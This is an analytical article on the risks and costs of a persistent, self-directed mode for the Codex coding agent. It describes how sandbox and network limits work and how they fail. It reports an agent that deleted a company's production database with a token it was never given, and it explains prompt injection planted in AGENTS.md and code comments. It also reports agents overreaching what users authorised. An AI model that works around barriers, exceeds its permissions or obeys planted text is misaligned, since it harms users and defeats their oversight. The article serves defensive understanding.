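If the user approves the request in the second row, the command runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox can't limit any damage it causes. In the last row, the only remaining barrier is the operating system's user account permissions. These usually prevent an ordinary account from deleting system folders, but they don't restrict an administrator, and people who maintain servers often use administrator accounts.

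None of these settings checks whether the deletion is a good idea. If the folder had been inside the project, the default settings would have allowed Codex to delete it without asking.

The file and network settings also affect each other. According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere on the computer, which can include files that hold passwords and keys. With the network off, a command that reads a key can't send it anywhere. One line of configuration turns the network on for workspace-write mode, and a user might add it just to let Codex download packages. A command could then read a key and use it on the service it belongs to, or send it to a stranger.

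Intermediate settings are also available. OpenAI (2026) describes the network policy it uses for Codex internally, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also uses rules that match the opening words of a command. One rule lets Codex list the contents of a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together) and read its logs, but doesn't cover deleting anything there. Administrators can impose requirements that users cannot override, and OpenAI's sample configuration permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes, which rules out full access.

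The basic design was still in place on 18 November 2026, when *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described file and network limits that users control on macOS, Linux and Windows. Such limits vary in strength. OpenAI's first Windows prototype tried to keep commands off the internet by changing settings that most programs check before they connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", since a program could ignore those settings and connect anyway. OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules tied to a separate Windows account that runs the commands. Strong designs can have bugs too. *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent* (Smith, 2026) reported flaws that had let code in downloaded projects run outside the Codex sandbox without approval. OpenAI fixed these flaws in August 2026.

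### Whether "no new permissions" is reassuring

Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* describes the mode as "a scheduling and lifecycle extension, not a privilege escalation". The published evidence for this is a written rule addressed to the model. If the software also leaves the sandbox and approval policy unchanged when Persistent mode is switched on, that helps users with tight settings, but an agent that already had full access would keep it and continue running.

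Such users are apparently common. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, writes that many people give agents full access to their computers and the internet and hope for the best. He gives no figures, and he was introducing sandbox tools from his own company, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But the motive he describes is easy to believe, because approving every action by hand is slow and tiring. Wiesen recalls that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to choose between approving nearly every command and turning on full access.

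Persistent mode would make full access more tempting. If Codex needs approval overnight, it has to wait until the user wakes up, and work may stop until then. According to OpenAI, Codex's scheduled tasks avoid this wait by using the "never" policy where an organisation allows it, so an action that needs more than the sandbox permits fails. This is safer, but it makes a persistent agent less useful. With the network off, for example, the agent couldn't contact a build server to check whether its own change had passed.

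Longer sessions could also make approvals that a user has already given cover more of the agent's work. When Codex asks for permission, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. In an ordinary session, the second choice might cover an hour of work on one problem. If a persistent session lasted for days, an approval given on Monday afternoon could still apply on Wednesday night, to a task the agent had chosen for itself. The agent's permissions would not have technically changed, but the user meant to approve something much narrower. OpenAI could prevent this by making approvals expire.

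More hours also mean more chances for error, so a risk that is small enough to ignore over an afternoon may not be small over a month. If each command has a probability *p* of causing serious damage, and the commands are independent, the chance of at least one such error in *n* commands is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a session of 100 commands has about a 1% chance of serious damage, and a session of 5,000 commands has about a 39% chance. These numbers are only an illustration. Many of a persistent agent's commands would be harmless checks, and real errors are not independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the same mistake many times.

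The best reply is that the enforced limits haven't changed and still apply to every action. If the operating system blocks writing to a folder, it blocks the five-thousandth attempt just as it blocks the first, and as Willison points out, a sandbox doesn't depend on any model's judgement. This reply is convincing when the user could accept the worst action the settings allow. An agent confined to a version-controlled project, with no network access, can do little more than waste a night's work, however long it runs.

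The argument is much less convincing for an agent with full access, because its worst permitted action might destroy the whole server, and every extra hour makes that more likely. The limits also apply to each action separately, so a sandbox that allows one edit to the project will allow thousands. By morning, the project may be full of changes that were each permitted but that nobody has read.

### Where the user's system ends

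According to WIRED, Codex in Persistent mode must get the user's approval before it changes anything outside the user's own system. The boundary of that system is unclear when the user's computer holds cloud credentials, which let commands run on that computer control machines and databases elsewhere.

An incident from April 2026 illustrates the problem, though it involved the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rather than Codex. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder of PocketOS reported that the agent had deleted the company's live production database and its backups. The agent did this in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

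*The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (2026) reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it without help. It searched the project's code for other credentials and found a Railway token with unrestricted permissions. The agent assumed that the token reached only the staging environment, a copy used for testing, and sent the deletion request with curl, a command for contacting web services. The guardrails that Cursor advertised against destructive actions did not activate. The article partly blames written rules, which the agent could read and ignore.

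With Codex's default settings, the search for a token would succeed or fail without any approval step, because Codex may read the project freely. The request to Railway would need the network, so Codex would have to ask first. If the user had turned the network on without restricting the destinations, Codex could send the request without asking. The limits on files wouldn't stop it, since the command changes nothing on the local disk. A list of allowed destinations would block the request only if it omitted Railway, and a team that hosts its product on Railway would have an obvious reason to include it.

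The written rule is harder to apply because the database was on a provider's machines but belonged to the founder's company. A model could reasonably count it as part of the user's own system. The same ambiguity could arise with lasertiger's server, since the report lists an operating-system version built for Amazon's cloud. If Codex was running on the server it damaged, everything it destroyed was local and arguably the user's own, so a rule about outside changes would not have covered it. The general rule against exceeding the user's request would have covered it, but would have prevented the damage only if the model followed it.

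The sandbox restricts commands based on where they write and whether they use the network, regardless of who owns what they affect. This is cruder than checking ownership but much easier to enforce. However, the sandbox can't distinguish a request that checks a database from one to the same service that deletes it, so that limit has to be set in the credential's permissions. If the token in the PocketOS project had allowed access only to the test copy, as the agent wrongly assumed, the production database would have survived.

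Users can also keep credentials away from the agent. Willison's tools run commands in a separate Linux system that can access only the folders the user has chosen. When a command contacts an approved service, a program outside that system adds the key to the request, so the agent never sees the key and can't leak it or try it on other services. The agent can still ask the approved service to do anything the key permits, including deleting a database, so the key's permissions should also be limited.

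According to its developer blog, OpenAI takes a layered approach to the persistent agents it runs internally, such as OpenClaw. The layers include Codex's sandbox, automatic review, monitoring and "agent identity". An agent with its own identity could have its own, narrower credentials, and a log could show which changes it made. Codex on a personal computer, by contrast, starts with the user's permissions.

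### Instructions planted in a project

A coding agent reads much text that its user did not write, including documentation, code comments and error messages. Attackers can plant instructions in this text, hoping the model will follow them, a technique known as prompt injection. The file AGENTS.md was an especially good place for such instructions. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the file loads into the model's context automatically, and OpenAI recommends using it for conventions, prohibitions and the definition of a finished task. A user can keep a personal AGENTS.md with default instructions, but where two files differ, the one closest to the current folder takes precedence. Before version 0.150.0 of Codex CLI, the AGENTS.md in a project downloaded from a stranger would therefore have overridden the user's own. That version ignores the project's file unless the user has marked the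 project as trusted.

Text planted by an attacker is more dangerous to an agent that chooses its own tasks, because the text no longer has to divert the agent from a request. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a date error, and a comment in the code says that maintainers should run a certain script after every fix. In an ordinary session, running the script is unrelated to the user's request, and the user may well notice it. In Persistent mode, the model finishes the fix and then looks for useful follow-up work. A conscientious programmer would look in comments about unfinished chores, so the attacker only has to write a comment that resembles one.

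An agent that runs for days also reads more text than one that runs for an hour, and it may return to a project after an attacker has changed it. This weakens the protection in 0.150.0, which depends on whether the user trusts the project as a whole. For example, a user may trust a project on Monday because its contents are harmless. If a contributor then alters AGENTS.md and the agent fetches the new version on Thursday, the project would presumably still count as trusted.

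The change also doesn't stop the agent from reading an untrusted project's other files, which it has to do to work on them. Text planted in those files no longer counts as project instructions, but the model still has to recognise that it shouldn't obey that text.

A planted comment might lead the agent to add an instruction to AGENTS.md. The manual suggests asking Codex to update this file when Codex makes the same mistake twice, and the file is not on the documentation's list of items that stay read-only inside a project. If the project is trusted, Codex could load the added instruction in later sessions, even after the comment is gone. Users can guard against this by checking changes to the file as carefully as changes to the code.

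Under the default enforced limits, a malicious script could damage the project but couldn't send the user's keys to anyone. Codex's web search also uses a stored index of pages by default, which reduces the agent's exposure to text that an attacker has just posted. With full access, the script could do anything the user can, and web search uses live pages by default. Granting full access for an overnight run therefore removes the enforced limits and exposes the agent to more hostile text.

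OpenAI's manual recommends starting with tight permissions and loosening them only for trusted projects or specific workflows that need it. This is sound advice, but a sandbox can't protect the user from code they later accept. For example, a planted instruction could lead the agent to weaken a password check. The sandbox would allow the edit because it is inside the project, and the harm would begin when the user published the code.

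### The comparison with the Hugging Face attack

Some coverage of Persistent mode conflated it with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models, rather than just comparing the two. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with a summary labelled as AI-generated, states that a Codex model escaped its sandbox during trials of Persistent mode. OpenAI says the attack arose from tests of hacking ability instead, and even TIC's en la Web, which criticised the mode, treated the two as separate.

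The comparison deserves more attention than the merged version, but the settings were very different. A test of hacking ability rewards a model for getting past defences, so an attack on the wrong target is an extreme form of the behaviour being rewarded. A Codex user who wants a bug fixed is not asking the model to get past any defences. The models in the test were also unreleased, whereas a finished Persistent mode would run on a model that OpenAI had judged fit for public release. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a released coding agent would attack someone else's systems.

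The July attack is better evidence about sandboxes, because the controls that failed were limits enforced by software outside the model. It suggests that such limits won't always work, particularly when a capable model is looking for a way around them. Codex's sandbox is different software, so the attack doesn't show that it would fail too, but it is a reason not to assume the sandbox is unbreakable.

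The PocketOS deletion, which happened during ordinary work, gives the comparison some support. Nobody had asked that agent to test any defences. When it met an obstacle, it looked for a credential that would get it past and used one that nobody had told it to use. That is far less sophisticated than breaking into another company, but the agent worked around a barrier when it should have stopped to ask. A persistent agent would meet many such barriers, some at night when nobody is available to ask.

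TIC's en la Web advised readers to check three things before switching on a persistent mode: which credentials the agent has, what it can touch outside the project, and what logs it leaves. The first two are especially important on a personal computer. An agent with full access to a machine that holds working keys may be able to do serious damage without breaking in anywhere, even though a released agent has much less reason to break in than a model in a hacking test.

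## What continuous running costs

A persistent agent with tight permissions and nothing left to do can still be expensive, because every check for new work uses tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI could measure this in Persistent mode, but the software firm Relux Works measured it in Goal mode, the closest released feature. Its *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (September 2026) describes a run in which one Codex agent coordinated several others and had to wait for them to finish. In 48 minutes, Goal mode started 173 new turns, each of which reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens of context. The loop ended when the model's provider refused further requests.

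During the wait, a new turn started about every 17 seconds. If each turn read its context once, the wait used between 21 million and 81 million tokens. The real total may be higher, because a turn that runs a check usually queries the model twice, once to request the command and once to respond to the result.

The firm also reviewed its archive of 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September 2026, which had used 59.2 billion input tokens (the tokens a model reads). The 52 sessions with Goal mode accounted for half of these, averaging about 570 million each, compared with about 8 million for each of the others. Some of this gap is expected because people choose Goal mode for long jobs. It is more worrying that an hour of waiting alone used between 83 million and 188 million input tokens, when half a million could have been enough. Over the summer, a $200 Pro account reached its weekly limit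 fifteen times, typically 23 hours into the week.

### Why the agent kept checking

Relux Works traced the loop to three features of Codex version 0.154. The harness started each turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ended. Goal mode counted the model as waiting only if it had polled a running process, meaning it had checked whether the process had finished. And the harness offered its pause tool, clock.sleep, only to OpenAI's recently released GPT-6 Astra. The agent in the 48-minute run used another developer's model, Muse Spark 1.3, so it lacked the tool and kept polling.

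Goal mode guards against loops by stopping automatic turns after a turn with no tool call. That didn't help here. Polling counts as a tool call, so an agent that polls on every turn never triggers the safeguard.

In *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, a user on OpenAI's forum described an agent running GPT-5.5 that needed a minor authorisation the goal hadn't covered. While waiting, it repeated itself four or five times a minute from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. and used up the user's $200 plan. Persistent mode's rule to stop and ask could cause the same loop on any night, unless the harness also stops querying the model until the user replies.

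The simplest remedy Relux Works suggests is to run goals on GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort, because that model already has the pause tool. The alternative is to turn on the tool for other models in Codex's configuration, wait for all helper processes with a single call, and give every goal a budget. The firm was adopting this approach but had not yet tested it at scale. It wants OpenAI to supply the pause tool whenever a goal is active and to leave a gap between turns, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does.

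Having the pause tool may not be enough if the model chooses too short an interval between checks. Tabbit's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) summarises a Reddit user's logs from a session in which GPT-6 Astra was coordinating two other agents. The model checked on them 47 times in a row, 30 seconds apart, and learned nothing new. Those checks used 7.13 million input tokens, about 68% of the coordinating agent's input for that turn, and produced about 3,200 output tokens. The figures are consistent with each other, at roughly 152,000 input tokens per check, but they cover only one session, and Tabbit could not recheck the original post.

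The Relux Works article gives stronger evidence for its explanation of how Codex works than for its token counts, because it links each claim in the explanation to public source code that other programmers can check. The session logs are unpublished, so the token counts depend on the word of one firm, which sells help with setting up agents. The firm was running about fifty sessions a day, and an ordinary user's sessions could look very different, so the finding that Goal mode used half of all tokens shouldn't be generalised.

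OpenAI has since made waiting cheaper, though it may not have made it less frequent. According to Codex Resets' *Tibo's 28-day Codex challenge*, a log of announcements by Thibault Sottiaux, Codex began on 16 October 2026 to keep context in its cache for longer and reuse it across subagents, which reduces the cost of each check but not the number of checks. Five days earlier, OpenAI had raised the default context for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 272,000 tokens to 500,000. The larger limit reduces compaction, which helps an agent remember its instructions, but a long session can then reread nearly twice as much at every step. Releasebot's collected notes for versions 0.165 to 0.170, which run to 18 November, list no change to how Goal mode waits, but OpenAI could have fixed the problem in one of the ten versions before those.

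### Steps, context and caching

The cost of running an agent is roughly the number of steps (queries to the model) multiplied by the size of the context. The action taken at each step hardly affects the cost. For example, the command to read the last few lines of a log is very short, but if the session history is 240,000 tokens long, the model processes all of it to issue that command.

Caching can lower the price of those tokens. A model computes internal values for each token it processes, and the provider can store them. If the next query begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the stored values and computes values only for the new text at the end. This suits agents because each query is usually the previous one plus a few lines. In the Relux Works archive, 97.8% of input tokens came from the cache.

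Cached input is 95% cheaper than uncached input on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives the standard price as $8 per million input tokens and the cached price as $0.40, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same rates. Suppose a persistent agent on this model has a context of 240,000 tokens and monitors a project for eight hours. If it takes one step every two minutes, the middle of the range that Persistent mode's instructions suggest for active work, it uses 7.2 million input tokens an hour.

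| | One step every 2 minutes | One step every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in eight hours | 240 | 16 |
| Input tokens | 57.6 million | 3.84 million |
| Cost without the cache | $460.80 | $30.72 |
| Cost if all input comes from the cache | $23.04 | $1.54 |

With 97.8% of the input cached, as in the Relux Works archive, the two-minute schedule would cost about $33 a night. That is far less than the $461 one might estimate from the token count alone, but it is still close to $1,000 a month for an agent that may have found nothing to do. On the older GPT-6 Astra, even a fully cached night would have cost $57.60, based on the cached price of $1 per million tokens in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

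These figures leave out the cost of the model's output. The checks in the Reddit user's session produced about 67 output tokens each, so 240 such checks would add around 65 cents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new models partly for using fewer output tokens, but this would barely reduce the cost of an agent that spends the night checking.

The example also assumes that the context stays the same size. If each check added just 200 tokens to the history, the context would pass 272,000 tokens after 160 checks, or five hours and twenty minutes. Above that size, OpenAI charges double for all the input in a request, including the cached part. Compaction would shrink the context, but the shortened history would no longer match the cached text, so OpenAI would charge full price for much of it in the next request.

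Longer waits can cost more because the cache expires. Storing text for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes, or $20 for 12 hours. An agent that wakes every half hour could wake just after the 30-minute cache expires and have to pay to store the whole context again. If that happened each time, its 16 steps would cost $38.40, more than the 240 cached steps of the two-minute schedule. Paying once for 12 hours of storage would reduce the night's cost to about $6. To avoid repeated storage charges, the Reddit user proposed waits of 20 to 25 minutes, assuming the cache would last half an hour, but was still testing the idea.

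The calculation is less certain for subscribers because OpenAI has not published the formula that turns tokens into a percentage of the usage limit. Codex receives only that percentage and the time of the next reset. Relux Works first argued that cached tokens seemed to count in full, but withdrew this after a discussion on Reddit because the rule it had relied on covers how many requests developers can send per minute, not subscription plans. The firm now thinks the cache discount probably applies to subscriptions too, since without it a heavy session would use up the limit in minutes.

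### OpenAI's 25-hour run

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes a much more attractive example of a long run. An OpenAI employee gave Codex an empty project, full access and instructions to build a design tool. The agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption, wrote about 30,000 lines of code and used about 13 million tokens. The illustrative night of two-minute checks uses more than four times as many tokens in a third of the time, and might produce nothing.

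But the two figures probably don't count the same thing. Choi doesn't say in the text whether the 13 million tokens include cached input. If they did, and the context averaged 100,000 tokens, Codex could have taken only about 130 steps, or one every eleven or twelve minutes. That seems too few for an agent that wrote so much code and ran tests and other checks after every milestone, so the total probably leaves out most of the text that Codex reread from the cache.

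If the 13 million tokens were nearly all uncached input, and the share of input that came from the cache was the same as in the Relux Works archive, the full count including cached input would be around 590 million. That is about 24 million tokens an hour, more than three times the rate of the illustrative night. The real figure could be well above or below this, since the share of cached input varies between sessions. Choi's run is good evidence that Codex could do a day of useful work without help, but the 13 million figure is not enough to conclude that such a day is cheap.

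### Limits on spending

The reasoning-effort menu doesn't cap spending, although Gizmodo read it that way. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* quotes WIRED as saying that choosing Persistent there lets Codex use computing power, tokens and time "for longer than existing modes". The ordinary levels, such as low and medium, don't cap spending either, because the cost of waiting depends mainly on how often the model rereads its context, not on how much it thinks at each step.

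Codex has separate budget controls. The most familiar is the budget on a goal, which *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) calls advisory. When the budget reaches its limit, the harness only adds a wrap-up instruction to the model's context, so the budget prevents further turns but doesn't interrupt one in progress.

A stricter control covers the whole run, including any subagents. OpenAI merged its settings into Codex in June 2026 with rka-oai's *add rollout token budget configuration* (2026). The user sets a total number of tokens, and every agent in the run draws on it. The harness gives the model reminders as the remaining total falls, by default after each tenth of the budget. When no tokens are left, it aborts the turn as if the user had interrupted it. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the limit as soft, because agents already receiving a response can finish it first.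 With large contexts and several agents, the run could exceed the budget by a noticeable amount, but the overrun ends when those responses finish.

This control is off by default (Vaughan, *Rollout Token Budgets*, 2026) and needs some care to set up. Every token counts in full unless the user changes the weights, so an agent with a context of 240,000 tokens would exceed a budget of 500,000 on its third step. Vaughan's example configuration counts each input token as a tenth of a token, to reflect its lower price, so each step uses 24,000 tokens of the budget. An agent that checks every two minutes would run out after about 42 minutes, while one that checks every half hour would use 384,000 and last the whole eight hours.

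A budget like this would suit Persistent mode well. The harness counts tokens whenever a response ends, so it shouldn't matter whether a user or a timer started the turn. But the budget covers a single run, while Persistent mode's instructions let the agent pursue tasks across sessions. If each session began with a new budget, the agent's total token use would have no cap. The published accounts of the mode don't cover this.

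Subscription limits also cap the user's losses, but they can be disruptive. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool* that Codex, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and several other OpenAI products all draw on one allowance. An agent that wastes the allowance overnight can therefore leave its user without ChatGPT in the morning. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily removed a second limit, on usage in any five-hour period. It had apparently returned by September, because the Reddit user saw usage rise from 53% to 100% of the limit during a single turn of about 33 minutes. The five-hour limit can interrupt work on a busy afternoon, but overnight it would stop a runaway agent from using up the whole week's allowance at once.

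### The "revenue machine" complaint

A Slashdot reader called Persistent mode a "permanent revenue machine", and was right about customers who pay by the token. Every unnecessary check adds to their bill, which is hard to predict because the model sets its own schedule. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* makes the same point about monitoring, which the agent may not end early on its own initiative. A conventional scheduled job runs at fixed intervals, so its owner can work out the cost in advance.

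OpenAI's incentive is different with subscribers, who pay a fixed price. Their wasted tokens use OpenAI's computing power without bringing in more money, unless they move to a more expensive plan or buy extra usage. OpenAI also gave usage away. According to Codex Resets, OpenAI reset everyone's limits five times between 6 and 17 October 2026, as part of a promotion in which Sottiaux promised users an improvement or a reset every day.

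Many subscribers nevertheless felt that they were getting less for their money. In *Codex limits spark frustration among subscribers*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one person complained of "token shrinkflation". Another had once found it so hard to reach the limit on a large plan that they ran extra loops to experiment, but now reached it within a couple of days of ordinary work. OpenAI may have reduced the allowance, but the Relux Works findings raise another possibility, that Codex had started using more tokens for the same work. A subscriber who sees only a percentage can't tell the two apart.

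There is little evidence that OpenAI designed Persistent mode to waste tokens. Its instructions discourage needless checks, which would be odd if the company were trying to maximise usage. But the instructions save money only if the model follows them and has the tools to do so. The Goal mode loop looks more like poor design than a scheme to sell tokens, but its users still lost their weekly allowance.

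Most of this waste is avoidable. Checking every half hour instead of every two minutes cuts token use by a factor of 15, and a notification can cut it much further. The agent starts a build and ends its turn, and the model reads nothing until the build finishes and a message from the build service starts one new turn. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* similarly recommends that ordinary software do the regular checks and the model handle only the exceptions. A simple script can check a build server's status all night at almost no cost.

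In the forum post *Feature Request*, newlido had already proposed letting Codex suspend a task and resume it on an outside signal, such as a new file, a finished process or a set time. The workaround was to end the turn and have a person send a message when the result appeared, so the agent could not continue on its own. A reply signed "Mark G." said the request was going to the team for logging.

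Many of the things a user might want watched don't send notifications. Longer sleeps between checks delay the agent's response. If a build fails one minute after a half-hourly check, the agent won't find out for another 29 minutes. That delay hardly matters overnight, but it could matter a lot if a website has just gone down.

Neither remedy reduces the cost of useless work, which may be the larger risk for an agent that finds its own tasks. The programmer Armin Ronacher let a group of agents decide how to build a version of Python with new features. After 35 hours and around 4 billion tokens, they had written a lot of code but, in his judgement, delivered nothing of value. A pause tool would probably have saved him little, because the agents seem to have been busy.

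## Unprompted messages and tasks the agent sets itself

Before it tested Persistent mode, OpenAI had released a product that chose its own work. ChatGPT Pulse, launched on 25 September 2025, did research for each user overnight and presented the results in the morning. It drew on past chats, stored memories and the user's feedback, as well as Gmail and Google Calendar if the user connected them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Someone training for a triathlon might get suggestions for the next stage, and someone with a trip in their calendar might get restaurant recommendations. Users received five to ten illustrated cards a day, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025).

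Pulse began as a preview for Pro subscribers. OpenAI intended to extend it to the cheaper Plus plan and eventually to everyone, but shut it down nine months later, when it was still available only on Pro.

### Why OpenAI ended Pulse

Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the closure of Pulse on 17 June 2026, the day it launched a new version of scheduled tasks. Pro users kept Pulse for another 14 days.

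OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* gives two reasons for replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks. The company had learned that proactive features work best when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user", and it had seen people use tasks heavily once these appeared alongside Pulse. Users who miss the briefing can ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails. This nearly recreates Pulse, with the main difference that the user has to ask for it.

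OpenAI gave no usage figures, so outsiders can't tell how many people read the cards. Its explanation does fit its report at launch that many of the students who tried Pulse early found it useful only after telling ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* offers a blunter explanation, arguing that Pulse kept returning to topics users had settled weeks earlier, raised things at the wrong times, and gave people more to read when they wanted things done. This is one commentator's opinion, but the first complaint is consistent with OpenAI's own warning that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. The complaint about timing is less convincing because Pulse delivered its cards once a day, in the morning.

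When Pulse made a stale suggestion, the user lost only the time it took to glance at a card. A coding agent that makes the same mistake could work all night improving code that its user has abandoned. It would also have to decide at every wake-up whether anything deserves a message, a decision that Pulse mostly avoided.

### How well models judge when to step in

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a person wants help. Volunteers, most of them students, ran a program that took a screenshot every second and logged the application in use. The researchers divided more than 500 hours of this activity into 28,528 events, each a continuous period in one application window. The volunteer was using an AI assistant in 7,222 of these events, and the researchers treated those as the moments when the person wanted help.

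For each test moment, a model received the previous five minutes of activity and had to decide whether to offer help. The researchers chose "no" moments that resembled the "yes" moments and left out easy cases, such as periods when the user was doing nothing. A second task was to predict what kind of help the user wanted. No model working from a prompt alone predicted this correctly more than about 38% of the time.

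DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best accuracy from a prompt alone in deciding when to step in, at 64.4%. A much smaller Llama model reached 74.0% after training on 741 examples from the volunteers' data. DeepSeek's published scores imply that about half of the test moments called for help, so guessing would achieve 50%, which makes both results less impressive. The same scores imply that DeepSeek offered help at 81% of the moments when people wanted it and at 52% of those when they didn't.

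A persistent agent would encounter far fewer useful moments than that. If it wakes every two minutes during the eight-hour night, it wakes 240 times. Suppose five of those wake-ups bring news worth a message. If the agent judges wake-ups with and without such news correctly 64.4% of the time, it sends about three useful messages (5 × 0.644) and 84 needless ones (235 × 0.356), so one message in 27 is worth reading. The table compares this agent with several others over the same night.

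| How the agent judges | Useful messages | Missed news | Needless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 64.4% of the time on both kinds | 3 | 2 | 84 |
| At DeepSeek-V3.2's error rates | 4 | 1 | 123 |
| At the trained Llama model's error rates | 5 | 0 | 110 |
| Catches 40% of news, stays silent at 99% of quiet wake-ups | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Never sends a message | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The Llama row assumes that its test was also half "yes" and half "no". The silent agent in the last row is useless even though it makes the right decision at 98% of wake-ups, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent would perform.

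The most important assumption is that few wake-ups warrant a message. If 50 of the 240 did, the agent in the top row would send 32 useful messages and 68 needless ones, which would be annoying but tolerable. The example also assumes that the agent decides afresh at every wake-up. A real agent would have its notes from the last check, and the Persistent mode template includes rules against repeating a message, so one misjudgement about a slow build might produce one needless message instead of forty.

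The benchmark score doesn't transfer directly to Codex either. Tang and colleagues had models judge whether a student at a screen was about to consult an AI assistant. Codex would have to decide whether a build result matters to someone who asked it to watch that build, which is usually easier. Most wake-ups with nothing to report would also be obvious cases, which the researchers left out. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o mini, were far weaker than those available to Codex users by late 2026. The figure of 84 needless messages is therefore probably much too high for watching a build.

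*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* overlooks these differences when it combines the benchmark's error rate with a wake-up every few minutes and concludes that incidents are "merely a matter of frequency". The score is more relevant when the agent suggests further work, because it does have to guess what a person wants.

In newer tests with stronger models, even the best model made many mistakes. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios built around 50 fictional people with email, calendars and files. At each test point, a model could look things up, then do nothing, alert the user, prepare something or act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They accepted 72.88% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 51.75% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the responses they rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far.

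The two models with the highest scores also did nothing most often, about 30% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Luna. Reading relevant records or files first also seems to help. Annotators accepted 59% of alerts when the model had done so and 41% when it hadn't. But the researchers designed the scenarios, so the results can't show how often these errors occur in everyday use. They also reset each scenario between test points, so the results don't capture the irritation that builds up over a week of unwanted alerts.

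A better model may not remove all of these errors, because people disagree about good timing. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) asked participants in real group chats when an AI's contribution should have appeared, and found persistent disagreement. An agent would have to learn its own user's preferences.

### The price of messaging sparingly

Persistent mode instructs the agent to message sparingly because interruptions are highly disruptive to programmers. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when interrupted during work on architecture or security. The timing of a message also affects how developers respond. In the field study *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), 15 professional developers received 229 unprompted suggestions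 over five days. They engaged with 52% of those that arrived at a natural break, such as just after a commit, and dismissed 62% of those that arrived mid-task.

The agent can also do harm by staying silent. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of news matters, *c* the harm from a needless interruption and *m* the harm from missing something important. Sending the message is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*). If an interruption wastes 15 minutes and missing a warning about a damaged database wastes ten hours, the agent should write whenever it is more than about 2.4% sure that there is a problem. For a minor fault that would waste half an hour, it should wait until it is at least 33% sure.

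"Sparingly" doesn't specify that threshold, so the model has to estimate both downsides itself. It may also fail to follow the instruction. *Proactive Agent* (2024), which introduced an earlier test, reported that most models often offered unnecessary help even when instructed to give only essential assistance. GPT-4o mini, for example, offered help to people who were only switching between programs. The restraint of the best models in HALO suggests that this has since improved.

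A model that follows the instruction well can still leave the user unaware of its mistakes. If the agent in the flaky-test example wrongly blames the network for the failed build, the same misjudgement also keeps it from reporting the failure. A short message saying that the build had failed, and why the agent thought the failure was harmless, would let the user check.

Software could make some of these decisions more predictable. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A watcher model estimates the probability of events such as an error or a new dialog box, and rules compare these estimates with fixed thresholds. The design controls when the agent acts, not when it sends messages, but a similar rule could, for example, require an alert for every failed deployment and leave less serious news to the model's judgement.

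### How follow-up work drifts

An agent that chooses its own tasks can move far from the original request in small, sensible steps. Suppose Codex fixes the flaky test, then finds the same fault in a function that many tests share. Repairing that function breaks two other tests, so Codex rewrites them. The new versions would be simpler with a newer testing library, so it upgrades the library. The user asked for one fix and now has to review a change that affects the whole project.

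To notice this, the agent has to compare each new task with the user's original request, which it may not have available. If it writes a new goal in its note for each follow-up, the note will soon describe only the library upgrade. Keeping the user's exact words in the note would be a simple precaution.

Pei and colleagues found many cases of overreach even within a single step. Annotators rejected 312 well-timed responses in which the model had carried out an action, and 238 of these (76%) went beyond what the user had authorised or the evidence supported. In one scenario, the agent had permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5, under the same restriction, added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning. The additions may have made the message more helpful, but they gave the recipient details that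 the user had not agreed to share.

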